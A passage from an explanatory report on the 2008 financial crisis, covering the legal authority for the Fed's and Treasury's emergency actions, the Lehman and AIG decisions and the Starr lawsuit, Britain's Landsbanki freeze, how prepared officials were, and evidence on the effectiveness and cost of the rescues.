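The legal argument was that section 13(3) allowed loans to any corporation, that the vehicle was a corporate borrower, and that setting it up was incidental to lending. The arrangement also had practical advantages, since the Fed controlled when to sell the assets, could wait for prices to recover, and published their value every week. But Alvarez and colleagues also write that no agency had the power to buy troubled assets before October 2008. The Fed came very close to buying the assets itself, because it created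 the borrower, managed it, took a share of the profits, and bore nearly all the risk of loss.

Commercial paper posed a different problem in October 2008 because much of it was neither endorsed nor secured. The Fed first hoped that private investors would put up money to absorb early losses, as JPMorgan had done for Maiden Lane, but investors were too frightened. The Fed's lawyers and economists then reasoned that an endorsement is a kind of insurance, and that the borrowers could insure one another. Every company in the programme paid a fee, and those with unsecured paper paid an extra premium. The money went into a pool to cover defaults.

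Suppose 200 companies each borrow $500 million for three months and pay a premium of 0.25%. The pool then holds $250 million against $100 billion of loans. If one company defaults and the Fed recovers half of what it is owed, covering the other half uses up the pool. If a second company defaults, the Fed bears the loss. The pool therefore gave much weaker protection than an ordinary endorser, who pledges its own credit for the whole debt. It was legally sufficient because the clause required only that the Reserve Bank be satisfied.

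The Treasury's use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund rested on the longest chain of reasoning. The Gold Reserve Act gave the Treasury the fund to steady the dollar, so Paulson had to argue that stopping the run on American money market funds would protect the dollar. He reasoned that the run would force the money market funds to sell assets at low prices, and that these sales would damage the American economy and spread the crisis abroad, which would then cause the dollar to fall.

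Each step of the argument was plausible in September 2008. But almost any severe financial crisis in the United States could weaken the dollar, so the argument put hardly any limit on what the fund could be used for. Congress seems to have recognized both points. Within weeks it allowed the guarantee to continue but prohibited the Treasury from using the fund that way again.

No court ruled on any of these four interpretations. The firms that received help had little reason to challenge it, so the agencies' own lawyers effectively decided what the law allowed. According to Alvarez and colleagues, only the AIG rescue led to a lawsuit over the agencies' powers.

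### Could the Fed legally have saved Lehman?

Officials read the condition generously for commercial paper, yet they cite it to explain why they let Lehman fail. Over the weekend of 13–14 September, the British bank Barclays was interested in buying Lehman. The purchase would have needed approval from regulators and shareholders, and until then somebody had to guarantee Lehman's trades or its creditors would keep leaving. JPMorgan had given such a guarantee when it bought Bear Stearns, but Barclays said on Sunday that it could not give one without a shareholder vote, which would mean a long delay.

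Officials considered two ways to save Lehman. The Fed could guarantee Lehman's trading debts without limit until Barclays completed the purchase, or lend Lehman enough to stay open on its own. Alvarez and colleagues say the law ruled out both. Nobody was willing to endorse a loan. Private firms that had looked at Lehman's accounts that weekend reported large hidden losses, so officials doubted its collateral could cover the amount it needed. AIG, by contrast, could pledge its shares in large, healthy insurance companies. The Fed did lend to Lehman's American securities dealer in the week after its parent went bankrupt, because the dealer held better assets.

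The economist Laurence Ball rejects this account in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), which draws on the records of the official inquiries into the crisis and the bankruptcy. He argues that Lehman had ample collateral to borrow the cash it needed. Holders of its long-term debt could not demand early repayment, so a lender had to replace only the funding that could be withdrawn quickly. The Fed already offered overnight loans to investment firms, and that same Sunday it widened the range of collateral it would accept for them. Ball thinks Lehman could have survived on such loans for some time, at little risk to the Fed, and either found a buyer or wound down in an orderly way.

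Ball also disputes that the law was the real reason officials let Lehman fail. He found no sign that they had first examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate or whether a loan would be legal. In his view, Paulson made the decision and the Fed's leaders deferred to him, although the Treasury had no legal authority over Fed loans. Ball thinks anger over earlier bailouts influenced Paulson, and that both Paulson and the Fed underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would do.

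Bernanke's statements at the time give Ball some support. He told Congress on 23 September 2008 that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure, and he did not say that the law had stopped him from preventing it. In his memoir *The Courage to Act* (2015), he explains that he and Paulson had agreed to be vague, because admitting that they lacked the power to save a large firm would have frightened the markets further. That is believable, but the legal explanation then rests largely on what officials said later.

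The officials have the better argument about the guarantee, because nobody can say how much collateral would secure a promise with no upper limit. Their argument against a secured loan is weaker. By 29 September another investment bank, Morgan Stanley, had borrowed $97.3 billion from the Fed, according to a table in the Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015), the trial ruling in the AIG case. The size of a loan was therefore not a legal obstacle. The Fed also accepted AIG's collateral a day after private bankers, who doubted AIG's worth, had refused to lend.

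Ball had years to study documents that officials could not have read in a weekend, and his estimates do not prove that a cautious lender should have been satisfied with Lehman's collateral on 14 September. A loan might also have kept Lehman going for only a few weeks. Still, section 13(3) left the judgement about security to the New York Fed. Its leaders had a respectable legal reason to refuse, but the evidence suggests that they could lawfully have made a secured loan if they had wanted to.

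### AIG's shareholders go to court

In 2011 Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the United States over the 79.9% of AIG that the government had taken as a condition of the loan. Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, controlled Starr. Almost 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. The trial lasted 37 days, and Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner all testified.

The central question was whether a power to lend includes a power to demand shares in the borrower. Starr made two claims that could not both succeed. It argued that the government took the shares without authority, which lawyers call an illegal exaction. It also argued, in the alternative, that the government had the authority but owed compensation, as it does when it takes land for a road.

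In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the government had acted illegally. He held that section 13(3) let the Fed lend and set an interest rate, but did not let it take ownership as payment. The government pointed to another section, which gives Reserve Banks the "incidental powers" they need to carry on banking. Wheeler replied that an incidental power can only help an agency do what Congress has already authorised. He also said the shares were not collateral, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, and the government was going to keep the shares.

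Some of those involved saw the risk at the time. On 17 September 2008, the day after the loan, a lawyer at the New York Fed's outside law firm wrote in an email that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

Wheeler nevertheless awarded nothing. Under the rule he had to apply, the shareholders' loss was the difference between what they had and what they would have had if the government had not acted. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would almost certainly have been worthless. One of AIG's financial advisers had told its directors much the same in 2008, that 20% of something was better than 100% of nothing. Wheeler was uneasy about the result and warned that the government could often ignore the limits in section 13(3) when it rescued a company, because no court would ever make it pay damages.

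Both sides appealed. On 9 May 2017 the Federal Circuit set aside Wheeler's finding of illegality and ordered the dismissal of the claim because Starr was the wrong party to bring it. When a company issues new shares for too little, the company itself is harmed, and the shareholders' losses follow from that harm. The right to sue therefore belonged to AIG, whose directors had decided not to use it. Shareholders can sue in their own right when a controlling shareholder enriches itself at the others' expense, but the judges held that a lender with overwhelming bargaining power is not a controlling shareholder. They said they did not need to decide whether section 13(3) allowed the government to take the shares.

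One of the three judges, Evan Wallach, wrote separately that it did. He pointed out that the clause left the form of security to the Reserve Bank and that taking shares is a common way to secure a loan. He also cited a regulation that lets national banks accept warrants as part of the price of a loan. But that regulation forbids the banks to use the warrants, whereas the government took voting shares in AIG and later sold its stake at a profit.

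Wallach also faulted Wheeler's use of draft memos that cast doubt on the Fed's power to hold voting shares. Wheeler had treated them as the views of Scott Alvarez, the Fed's top lawyer. According to Wallach, junior staff had written them, and Alvarez had crossed out the passage in question.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. Wheeler's finding therefore has no legal force, and Wallach's opinion was never binding. The courts have not decided whether the Fed could take ownership of a borrower under the 2008 law.

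Many summaries describe these rulings imprecisely. JURIST's headline, *Appeals court upholds AIG bailout* (2017), suggests that the judges approved the rescue, and Justia describes the shares as collateral. Menon attributes the finding of illegality to a 2012 decision, which the court made before the trial. Alvarez and colleagues correctly write that the challenge was unsuccessful, but they leave out that the appeal court avoided the main question. The two rulings are reported at 121 Fed. Cl. 428 and 856 F.3d 953, as cited in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018).

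### Britain's use of an anti-terrorism law

British ministers also used a power from an unrelated statute, but theirs came with a deadline. In October 2008 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed. It had taken deposits from about 300,000 British savers through its online brand Icesave, and ministers feared Iceland would protect its own savers and leave the British ones unpaid. On 8 October the UK Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001.

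Parliament had passed that Act three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its freezing power extends beyond terrorism. The Treasury may use it if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or resident has acted, or is likely to act, "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy". That wording covered Landsbanki more easily than a law about the dollar covered money market funds. Many Icelanders were still outraged that Britain had used an anti-terrorism law against a bank from a friendly country, and tens of thousands signed a petition in protest.

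The Act let ministers freeze the assets at once, but the Landsbanki order would have lapsed after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approved it. Both did, and the Treasury lifted the order in June 2009. By contrast, a loan under Section 13(3) needed no vote in Congress before or afterwards.

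## How much had been prepared, and how much was improvised?

To use a legal power to lend, an agency must be able to value collateral, write loan contracts and send the money, and these skills take years to build. The authorities lent to banks quickly in 2008 largely because they had built these skills beforehand. Officials knew much less about the rest of the financial system, and the US Treasury's plan for a general collapse was a ten-page memo. Most of the evidence comes from the officials themselves, though Britain's state auditor independently examined how much had been prepared there.

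### What was ready

The Reserve Banks routinely make short loans to ordinary banks, whose books government examiners can inspect. The New York Fed's trading desk also deals in government bonds almost every working day with a group of large securities firms. So when the Fed decided to lend to investment banks in March 2008, it already traded with the borrowers and knew what collateral they used. Alvarez and Dudley (2018), in *Nonbank Financial Institutions*, recall that the Fed was developing the new facility while it was still looking for a buyer for Bear Stearns. (Dudley ran the trading desk at the time.) The Fed did not have to recruit a team first. Logan, Nelson and Parkinson (2018), in *Novel Lender of Last Resort Programs*, report that they all held regular posts in the Fed's markets, monetary affairs or research departments during the crisis.

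The Fed's lawyers knew their old statutes well. The Board had published a history of its lending powers in 1973, and Alvarez and colleagues still rely on it for how the Board read section 13(3) in 1932. Such knowledge also helped when the Fed auctioned loans to banks. The law required the Fed to set the interest rate on its loans, but bidders determine the rate in an auction. The lawyers found a precedent that a newcomer would probably have missed. The Fed used a formula to set the rate on seasonal credit, a minor programme for small banks in farming and holiday areas, and the lawyers treated the auction as another formula.

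Officials also had experience from smaller shocks. The Fed publicly offered to lend to banks after the stock market crash of 1987 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2001 it also opened dollar swap lines with the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada for 30 days. The swap lines of December 2007 followed the same pattern, but they were eventually needed for two years and for fourteen central banks.

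Bernanke had studied the Great Depression for much of his academic career. In a 1983 paper that Judge cites, he argued that bank failures had made the Depression much worse by cutting off credit. This gave him a strong reason to act early and on a large scale. The paper explained why bank failures do damage, but he could not have learned from it how much AIG owed or that Lehman's bankruptcy would start a run on money market funds.

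### The "Break the Glass" plan

Paulson expected a crisis of some kind. Swagel (2009), the Treasury's chief economist from December 2006, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that when Paulson arrived at the Treasury in the summer of 2006, he told staff to prepare for one, because credit had been easy for so long. Staff considered terrorist attacks, power blackouts, the failure of a large financial firm and heavy losses at hedge funds. Paulson also revived a working group of the main financial regulators, whose heads then met regularly.

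In February 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work with the Fed on options for a much worse crisis, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) by Jester, Nason and Norton, who later helped design the purchases of bank shares. Treasury officials Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote the resulting memo, "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", which went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April. They assumed that American financial firms would lose about $250 billion on mortgage bonds, and proposed a government fund of $500 billion. The table lists their four options.

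| Option | How it would help banks | What became of it by January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy mortgage assets from banks | Banks get cash for bonds that hardly anyone will buy | Paulson asked Congress for money to do this, then dropped the idea |
| Insure the assets | The Treasury covers losses above an agreed level | Used for some of Citigroup's assets |
| Buy shares in banks | Banks have more capital to absorb losses | Became the main use of TARP money |
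| Refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee | Fewer borrowers default, so the bonds recover | Not tried on a large scale |

Paulson and Bernanke approved the memo in April and shelved it. All four options needed money from Congress, and they saw no chance of getting it while the economy was still growing. Jester and colleagues add that officials feared a refusal might set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. Swagel thought Congress would act only if Paulson and Bernanke could say the financial system was about to fail, and that "by then it could well be too late".

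The Treasury returned to the memo's options in the week Lehman failed, and on 20 September it sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund. McCormick (2023), in *Break the Glass*, writes that the memo "formed the bones" of TARP. That is fair for the list of options, but Kashkari, whom Paulson put in charge of TARP, described the memo as "No details just concepts" in Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018). He also said the $700 billion reflected Paulson's judgement of how much Congress would accept. Kashkari had guessed that he would need about a dozen staff, but six months later the programme had hired 140.

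Paulson's preferred option, buying mortgage securities at auction, turned out to be the slowest. Advisers told the Treasury that it could not run even test auctions of a few hundred million dollars before December. Staff had done more work on buying bank shares, but had assumed that the government would match money from private investors. By October there were hardly any such investors, so officials had to write new terms. Swagel says they did this almost from scratch between 9 and 13 October.

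The memo probably helped most by getting the Treasury and the Fed to discuss the problem six months early. It correctly identified a shortage of capital. But it gave officials no legal power, contracts or staff, and getting those took the time in October.

### What was missing

The Fed did not supervise the big investment banks, and it began to see their finances regularly only when it started lending to them in March 2008. Alvarez and Dudley explain that firms had to supply the information as a condition of borrowing. That June the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission tested whether Lehman could survive a run, and found that it lacked the cash and capital to withstand even a milder run than the one on Bear Stearns. The authorities had three months' warning, which they used to press Lehman to raise money. They had no comparable information about AIG, which did not borrow from the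 Fed until the day of its rescue.

There was also no agreed procedure for deciding whether to lend to such firms. Alvarez and Dudley say that in practice officials asked whether the firm's failure would badly damage the economy, whether lending to the wider market could contain the damage, and whether a loan would keep the firm alive. Nobody had settled in advance how to answer these questions or who should do the analysis. GAO found that staff never finished a written recommendation on AIG.

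The biggest gap was that regulators had no way to wind down a large non-bank, so the only choices for Lehman and AIG were ordinary bankruptcy or a rescue. The FDIC could wind down banks, and had dealt with more than a thousand failing ones since 1980. On 25 September 2008, ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, regulators closed Washington Mutual, a bank about half Lehman's size. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same evening, and its branches opened the next morning. The bank's bondholders lost heavily, which frightened creditors of other banks, but depositors lost nothing.

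Preparing for a run on money market funds had seemed unnecessary. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*, parent companies had almost always covered a fund's losses. These rescues made the funds look safer than they were and left the government with no experience of a run on them.

Britain had rehearsed a banking crisis but had no law for dealing with one. From 2004 the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, held joint exercises on threats ranging from a cyber attack to a flu pandemic. One of the first simulated a major financial firm running short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the report on that exercise noted that officials had done little thinking about how to handle an insolvent firm whose collapse would endanger others, or about who should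 handle it. The economy was doing well, and the Treasury gave priority to other crisis planning.

In 2005 the three authorities concluded that the law let them either allow a troubled firm to fail or bail it out, and that these two options would not be enough in a crisis. Two more exercises followed, in December 2006 and March 2007, and in May 2007 the authorities agreed to prepare a public consultation on changing the law. They published the first discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock. The chairman of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, Edward Leigh, said that the Treasury had been "caught flat-footed", according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

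Ministers took five months to find a permanent solution for Northern Rock, partly because they first looked for a private buyer and partly because they needed a new law to nationalise it. That law came into force on 21 February 2008, and they took over the bank the next day. In September they used the same law to break up another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, over a weekend.

### The experts who missed the crisis

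The institutions that fought the crisis had failed to foresee it, and some had helped to cause it. In March 2007 Bernanke told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". In 1994 Congress had given the Fed the power to ban abusive mortgage lending, but the Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after most of the bad loans had been made. Swagel writes that the Treasury considered the new financial products fundamentally good, though staff worried about how the products would perform under stress.

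Supervision of securities firms was especially light. Alvarez and Dudley acknowledge that regulators concentrated on protecting these firms' customers and paid little attention to what a failure would do to other firms. The assets of securities dealers rose from 28 times their capital in 2001 to 45 times in 2008. At that level, a fall of just over 2% in the value of its assets makes a firm insolvent. Large commercial banks, which had to meet stricter rules, held assets worth 8 or 9 times their capital and could survive a fall of about 11%.

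Close supervision did not guarantee good judgement either. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had created to support the mortgage market, had about $5 trillion in liabilities and their own federal regulator. In July 2008 the regulator said they had enough capital, using a legal definition that counted tax credits the companies could use only if they became profitable again. Paulson brought in a team from the bank Morgan Stanley, which reported within weeks that both companies appeared deeply insolvent. The government took control of them on 7 September.

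Containing a crisis arguably takes different skills from predicting one. Kashkari told Marketplace that nobody ever knows when a crisis will come or how bad it will be. The FDIC can close a failed bank competently without having predicted its failure. When Paulson told his staff to prepare, he was thinking of something like the hedge fund collapse of 1998, but the contacts they built among regulators were still useful when the trouble came from mortgages.

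This is a good answer to the complaint that officials did not foresee the date or the cause of the panic. It is less convincing once the panic has begun, because officials then have to predict the next few days or months, and they often got those predictions wrong. After the Fed started lending to investment banks in March 2008, Treasury officials thought the risk of another sudden collapse had largely passed. On the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the mood at the Treasury was good, since the market had been "allowed to work". Kashkari said that underestimating the severity of the crisis was the one mistake they kept making.

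Supervision and crisis management were also less separate than the reply implies. If regulators had examined AIG's contracts closely in 2006, they would have had a better chance of predicting its trouble, and they would have known how much money it needed in September 2008. The British authorities, by contrast, had identified the weakness in their law three years before the run, but they needed to give bank failure a higher priority, and Parliament had to change the law.

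Prior expertise explains the speed of the response best where the authorities already dealt with the firms in trouble. Elsewhere, they acted fast mainly because they were willing to commit public money before they knew how much they would need. The size of the commitments was also new. *The Federal Reserve as Lender of Last Resort during the Panic* (Kuttner, 2008) quotes the economist Allan Meltzer, who wrote a history of the Fed, as saying that the Fed "has never done something like this before".

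The table shows what existed before each of the main interventions and what officials had to add.

| Intervention | People | Tool | Plan | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan auctions for banks, December 2007 | Fed lending staff | Routine loans to banks | Details settled in late 2007 | Bidders set the interest rate |
| Dollar swap lines | Central bank staff in regular contact | Swap lines, used in 2001 | 2001 agreements as a model | Fourteen partners, four of them eventually without a limit |
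| Rescue of Northern Rock | UK Treasury team of 17; Bank of England | Central bank loans | Exercises, but no procedure for a failing bank | Guarantee for savers; nationalisation law |
| Rescue of Bear Stearns | New York Fed staff and Fed lawyers | Section 13(3), unused since the 1930s | None known | A company to hold the unwanted assets |
| Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Their regulator and the US Treasury | Government control, made easier by a July 2008 law | Prepared in August 2008 | Promise of up to $200 billion in capital |
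| AIG loan | New York Fed staff, who did not supervise AIG | Section 13(3) | None; terms adapted from a failed private loan | Loan to an insurance group in return for 79.9% of it |
| Guarantee of money market funds | US Treasury staff | Exchange Stabilization Fund, meant for the dollar | None known | The guarantee itself |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | New York Fed markets staff | Section 13(3) and the company structure used for Bear Stearns | None known | Fed credit for industrial companies |
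| UK bank package, October 2008 | UK Treasury team with a year's crisis experience | Government bills lent against bank assets since April 2008 | In preparation before RBS ran out of cash | Shares in banks; guarantees of their borrowing |
| US purchases of bank shares | Small US Treasury team and bank regulators | None until Congress passed TARP | One of four options in "Break the Glass" | The law, the terms and most of the staff |
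| FDIC guarantee of bank debt | FDIC staff | Deposit insurance and the systemic risk exception | None known | Cover for bonds as well as deposits |

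## Did the interventions work, and what did they cost?

The worst of the panic passed within months of the October 2008 measures, and most of the large American banks survived. That doesn't prove the measures worked, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Comparing markets before and after each measure can mislead. Central banks stepped in on the worst days, so a useful programme can look harmful if markets keep falling after it starts. Authorities also announced several measures at once, so people may credit a programme that did nothing for a rise in markets. On 19 September alone, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, the Fed offered to finance purchases of the funds' commercial paper, and Paulson unveiled the plan that became TARP.

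Economists have tried to deal with this by comparing firms that could benefit from a programme with similar firms that could not. These comparisons give fairly reliable answers about one programme at a time. Other economists have simulated the whole economy with and without the response. That is closer to what most people want to know, but the results depend heavily on assumptions.

### The loans for money market funds

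The best evidence concerns the Fed's programme that lent banks money to buy asset-backed commercial paper from money market funds. *How Effective Were the Federal Reserve Emergency Liquidity Facilities?* (Duygan-Bump, Parkinson and colleagues, 2010) uses the complete record of the programme's loans. To separate the programme's effect from that of the Treasury guarantee, the study compares funds that held a lot of asset-backed paper with funds that held little. The guarantee protected investors whatever a fund owned, but the Fed financed only asset-backed paper, so if the Fed's loans mattered, funds that held more of it should have recovered more.

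Suppose before 19 September a fund with a lot of asset-backed paper is losing 6% of its assets a day, and a fund with very little is losing 4%. A week later both are losing 1% a day. Withdrawals have slowed by five percentage points at the first fund and three at the second. Under this method, the two-point difference is the estimated effect of the Fed's programme. The three points common to both funds could be due to the guarantee, TARP or anything else that happened that week.

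In daily data for 12 to 26 September, withdrawals slowed more at funds with more eligible paper. The researchers also compared the interest rate on asset-backed paper with the rate on the sponsoring bank's unsecured paper, which the Fed would not finance. After the announcement, the asset-backed rate fell by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points relative to the unsecured rate. Asset-backed paper paid 4.8% on average in those days and unsecured bank paper 2.2%, so the programme seems to have removed a good part of the gap but far from all of it.

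The Fed lent the full value of the paper and bore the risk of default, so funds could have used the programme to offload bad paper. They do not seem to have done so in the first two months. The funds with the heaviest withdrawals used the programme most, and paper from riskier sponsors was no more likely than other paper to end up at the Fed. By the spring of 2009, paper from riskier sponsors had become more likely to end up there. In June the Fed restricted the programme to funds that had lost at least 5% of their assets to withdrawals in a day or 10% in five business days. It closed the programme in February 2010 without a credit loss.

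All five researchers worked for the Fed, three of them at the Boston Reserve Bank, which ran the programme. Their method also cannot show whether the Treasury guarantee alone would have stopped the run. But a general recovery in confidence would not easily explain why the eligible paper, and the funds that held it, improved most.

### The dispute over loan auctions

The effect of the Term Auction Facility, the Fed's loan auctions for banks, is more disputed. It was meant partly to reduce the gap between the interest rate banks charged one another for three-month loans and the overnight rate that markets expected over the same three months. This gap averaged 0.11 percentage points before August 2007 and 0.67 over the next year. Banks might have charged the extra interest because they wanted to hoard cash or because they feared that borrowers would default. The auctions could relieve a shortage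 of cash but couldn't make borrowers less likely to default.

Taylor and Williams (2009), in *A Black Swan in the Money Market*, concluded from daily data up to August 2008 that fear of default was the main cause of the wide gap between the rates banks charged each other for term loans and expected overnight rates. When the annual cost of insuring banks' debt against default rose by one percentage point, the gap typically rose by more than half a point. They found no consistent fall in the gap on the days of the Fed's loan auctions or the four days after. They also pointed out that investors other than banks wanted almost the same high rates to lend to banks, even though they had less reason to hoard cash. And the auctions did not add cash to the banking system as a whole, because the Fed sold securities to offset them.

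McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang, economists at the New York Fed, replied that this method would miss a lasting effect. If an auction permanently cut the gap from 0.70 to 0.68 points, the gap would still be 0.68 a week later, so comparing auction days with other days would show almost no effect. In *The Effect of the Term Auction Facility* (2008, revised 2017), they looked at daily changes in the gap instead. The gap fell by about 0.02 points on days with an auction or news about one, and by about 0.06 on days when the Fed or another central bank announced something new. In *Did the Fed's Term Auction Facility Work?* (2011), a summary for general readers, they concluded that the facility had worked as intended.

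Their statistical criticism is sound, but their own test is not powerful either. They generated 100,000 sets of artificial data in which a single event lowered the gap by 0.02 points. The method Taylor and Williams had used gave a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, which is what chance alone would produce. Their own method did so about 10% of the time. Thornton (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Unconventional Monetary Policy*, takes a third view. He argues that the first announcement backfired, raising risk premiums because investors took it as a sign that the crisis was worse than they had thought.

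The auctions probably helped a little. Banks bid for more than the Fed offered at every auction up to August 2008. But by then the Fed had about $150 billion of auctioned loans outstanding and the gap was still several times its normal size, which supports the view that banks doubted one another's solvency. In *Economic Policy and the Financial Crisis* (2009), Taylor goes further and blames the government for prolonging the crisis by treating those doubts as a shortage of cash. Judge makes a similar criticism of the Fed's first year. None of this evidence covers the weeks after Lehman failed, when governments finally put capital into the banks.

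### Simulating a crisis without a rescue

The best-known estimate of the overall effect of the American response comes from Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, and Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics. They ran a statistical model of the American economy with and without the policies of late 2008 and early 2009. According to *2 economists imagined a financial crisis without stimulus or bailouts. It's … ugly* (2015), the version without the policies left out the special measures, from the bank rescues to the tax cuts and public spending of 2009, but kept the Fed's interest rate cuts to zero and the benefits and taxes that adjust automatically in a recession.

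*The Financial Crisis: Lessons for the Next One* (Blinder and Zandi, 2015) estimates that without the policies, output would have fallen by nearly 14% from its peak, instead of just over 4%. The economy would have shrunk for more than three years, over twice as long as it did, and more than 17 million jobs would have been lost, about twice the actual number.

John Taylor criticized an earlier version of the Blinder-Zandi paper in *More on the Blinder-Zandi Working Paper on the Crisis* (2010), on his blog Economics One. He objected that the two economists had simply run the policies through a model without looking at what the policies had done in practice. His own work on the data had led him to very different conclusions. An economist who had once worked for Blinder wrote in *What Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi Don't Get* (RealClearMarkets, 2010) that the profession had abandoned such models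 thirty years earlier. In his view, they suited an economy of factory workers, whom firms hire and dismiss as demand changes, better than one of office workers.

Taylor's objection is serious. To simulate the economy without the rescue, a modeller has to assume how much harder it would have become to borrow, and that assumption can't be based on experience because the modern American economy has never gone through such a collapse. If the modeller assumes that almost no one could have borrowed, the rescue will look very valuable. The closest historical case is the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1933, according to figures that Judge cites, 10,763 of the country's 24,970 commercial banks failed and output fell by about 30%. Too much else went wrong in those years to treat that as a forecast for 2008, but it makes a 14% fall in output look possible.

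The estimate also combines the financial rescue with the later spending programme. The Manhattan Institute, which was sceptical of the spending, pointed out that in Blinder and Zandi's own results the financial measures had a much larger effect than the spending. The difference matters here because the financial measures were largely the work of the agencies, while Congress legislated the spending.

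The rescue therefore probably prevented a much deeper recession, but nobody knows how much deeper. The estimate also compares the actual response only with no special response, so it does not show whether officials chose the best measures or could have achieved the same result with less public money.

### Three figures for the cost

Defenders of the response often say that the Fed recovered all its emergency loans with interest. The usual figure for TARP is a loss of about $30 billion. Deborah Lucas's *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) estimates that the American bailouts cost about $500 billion, or 3.5% of a year's output. All three can be true because they cover different programmes and measure cost differently.

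The first two are about cash. By the count of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, the Treasury paid out $439 billion of the $700 billion that TARP allowed. As Lucas explains in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (2024), it recovered what it had put into the big banks. The net loss came from AIG, the car makers and grants to prevent foreclosures on homes. (TARP's accounts leave out the 79.9% stake in AIG that the government took with the Fed's loan.)

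Lucas measures cost at fair value, meaning the price at which a private investor would have taken on the same risk in an orderly market. A loan can have a cost in this sense even if the borrower repays it in full. Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 2% and lends it to a shaky bank for a year at 5%. There is a 90% chance that the bank repays the full $105 million, and a 10% chance that it fails and the government recovers only $40 million. The average repayment is $98.5 million. Private investors would want an average return of 8%, because the bank is most likely to fail in a slump, when they can least afford the loss. They would therefore pay only $91.2 million for the loan, so its cost to the government at fair value is $8.8 million.

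| How the government counts | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, if the bank repays | 105 received, less 102 owed on its own borrowing | Gain of 3.0 |
| Expected losses, at the government's own interest rate | 100 − 98.5 ÷ 1.02 | Cost of 3.4 |
| Fair value | 100 − 98.5 ÷ 1.08 | Cost of 8.8 |

The middle row roughly follows the method American budget law uses for most government loans. The bank receives a subsidy of $8.8 million on the day of the loan, whatever happens later, much as a homeowner given free fire insurance receives something valuable even if the house never burns down.

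The same difference appears in the real programmes.

| Programme | Fair-value cost when it began | Cash result |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $311 billion | Gain of $58 billion by 2014 |
| TARP | $90 billion | Loss of about $30 billion |
| Fed emergency lending | $21 billion | Repaid with interest |

The remaining $76 billion of Lucas's total came from government mortgage insurance, a fund for small-business lending and the FDIC's wider guarantees. Almost three-quarters of the total came from mortgage losses at Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, which are not included in the figures for the Fed or TARP. The Fed's share was small because it usually took good collateral and lent for short periods.

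Some of the estimates are rough. Lucas's $10 billion figure for the FDIC assumes a 10% chance that the agency would have to draw its whole $500 billion credit line from the Treasury, and that it would then fail to repay a fifth. She calls the assumption "fairly arbitrary but not implausible". The date of the estimate matters even more. In 2006, when a collapse seemed unlikely, Lucas and a colleague valued the unwritten government guarantee of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at about $8 billion over ten years. The same commitment cost $311 billion once the collapse had begun.

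Some people object that a government should not count risk as a private investor does, because it can borrow cheaply in a slump and spread losses over millions of taxpayers. Lucas answers that the government can borrow cheaply only because taxpayers back its debt. If the loans go bad, taxpayers face higher taxes or spending cuts, probably when many of them are already poorer. Fair value is clearly the better measure of what the banks received. It is less suitable for judging the rescue as a whole, because it leaves out the benefits of stopping the panic. Lucas (2018) says the indirect effects are much harder to measure.

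### Who gained

Creditors gained the most from the rescues. By the time a government rescues a company, the company's shares have usually lost most of their value, and the rescue often dilutes them further, but its bonds recover. Before the crisis, Fannie Mae's ten-year borrowing rate was less than 0.1 percentage points above the US Treasury's. Just before the rescue, the gap was 2 points, and investors who held its bonds through that period recovered their investment. The public does not know who most of them were, though foreign governments held a significant share of the bonds.

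The subsidies also varied widely between firms. By Lucas's figures, AIG received a subsidy of $25.2 billion in a $40 billion share purchase, or 63%, while Wells Fargo received $1.75 billion in a $25 billion purchase, or 7%. AIG and Citigroup together received $44.7 billion of the $62.5 billion in subsidies that went to large institutions.

In *Paulson's Gift* (2010), Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales measured how the prices of the banks' shares and debt changed when the government announced the October 2008 share purchases and debt guarantee. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they estimated that the banks' shares and debt together gained about $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $21–44 billion. The bondholders of Citigroup and the three former investment banks gained the most, while JPMorgan's shareholders lost.

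JPMorgan's loss is surprising because Lucas finds that the Treasury overpaid for its shares too. JPMorgan may have been attracting customers as one of the safer banks, and lost that advantage when the government made its rivals safe as well.

The gain of roughly $100 billion after costs suggests that the plan did more than move money from taxpayers to banks, probably by making costly bankruptcies less likely. But European governments announced their own rescues over the same few days, and adjusting for market movements cannot fully remove their effect. The figure also leaves out anyone who did not own a bank's shares or debt. Lacker points to one such group, investors who had kept cash to buy assets cheaply in a crisis. When the Fed supports prices, it helps sellers at the expense of these investors.

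### Did each rescue make the next one more likely?

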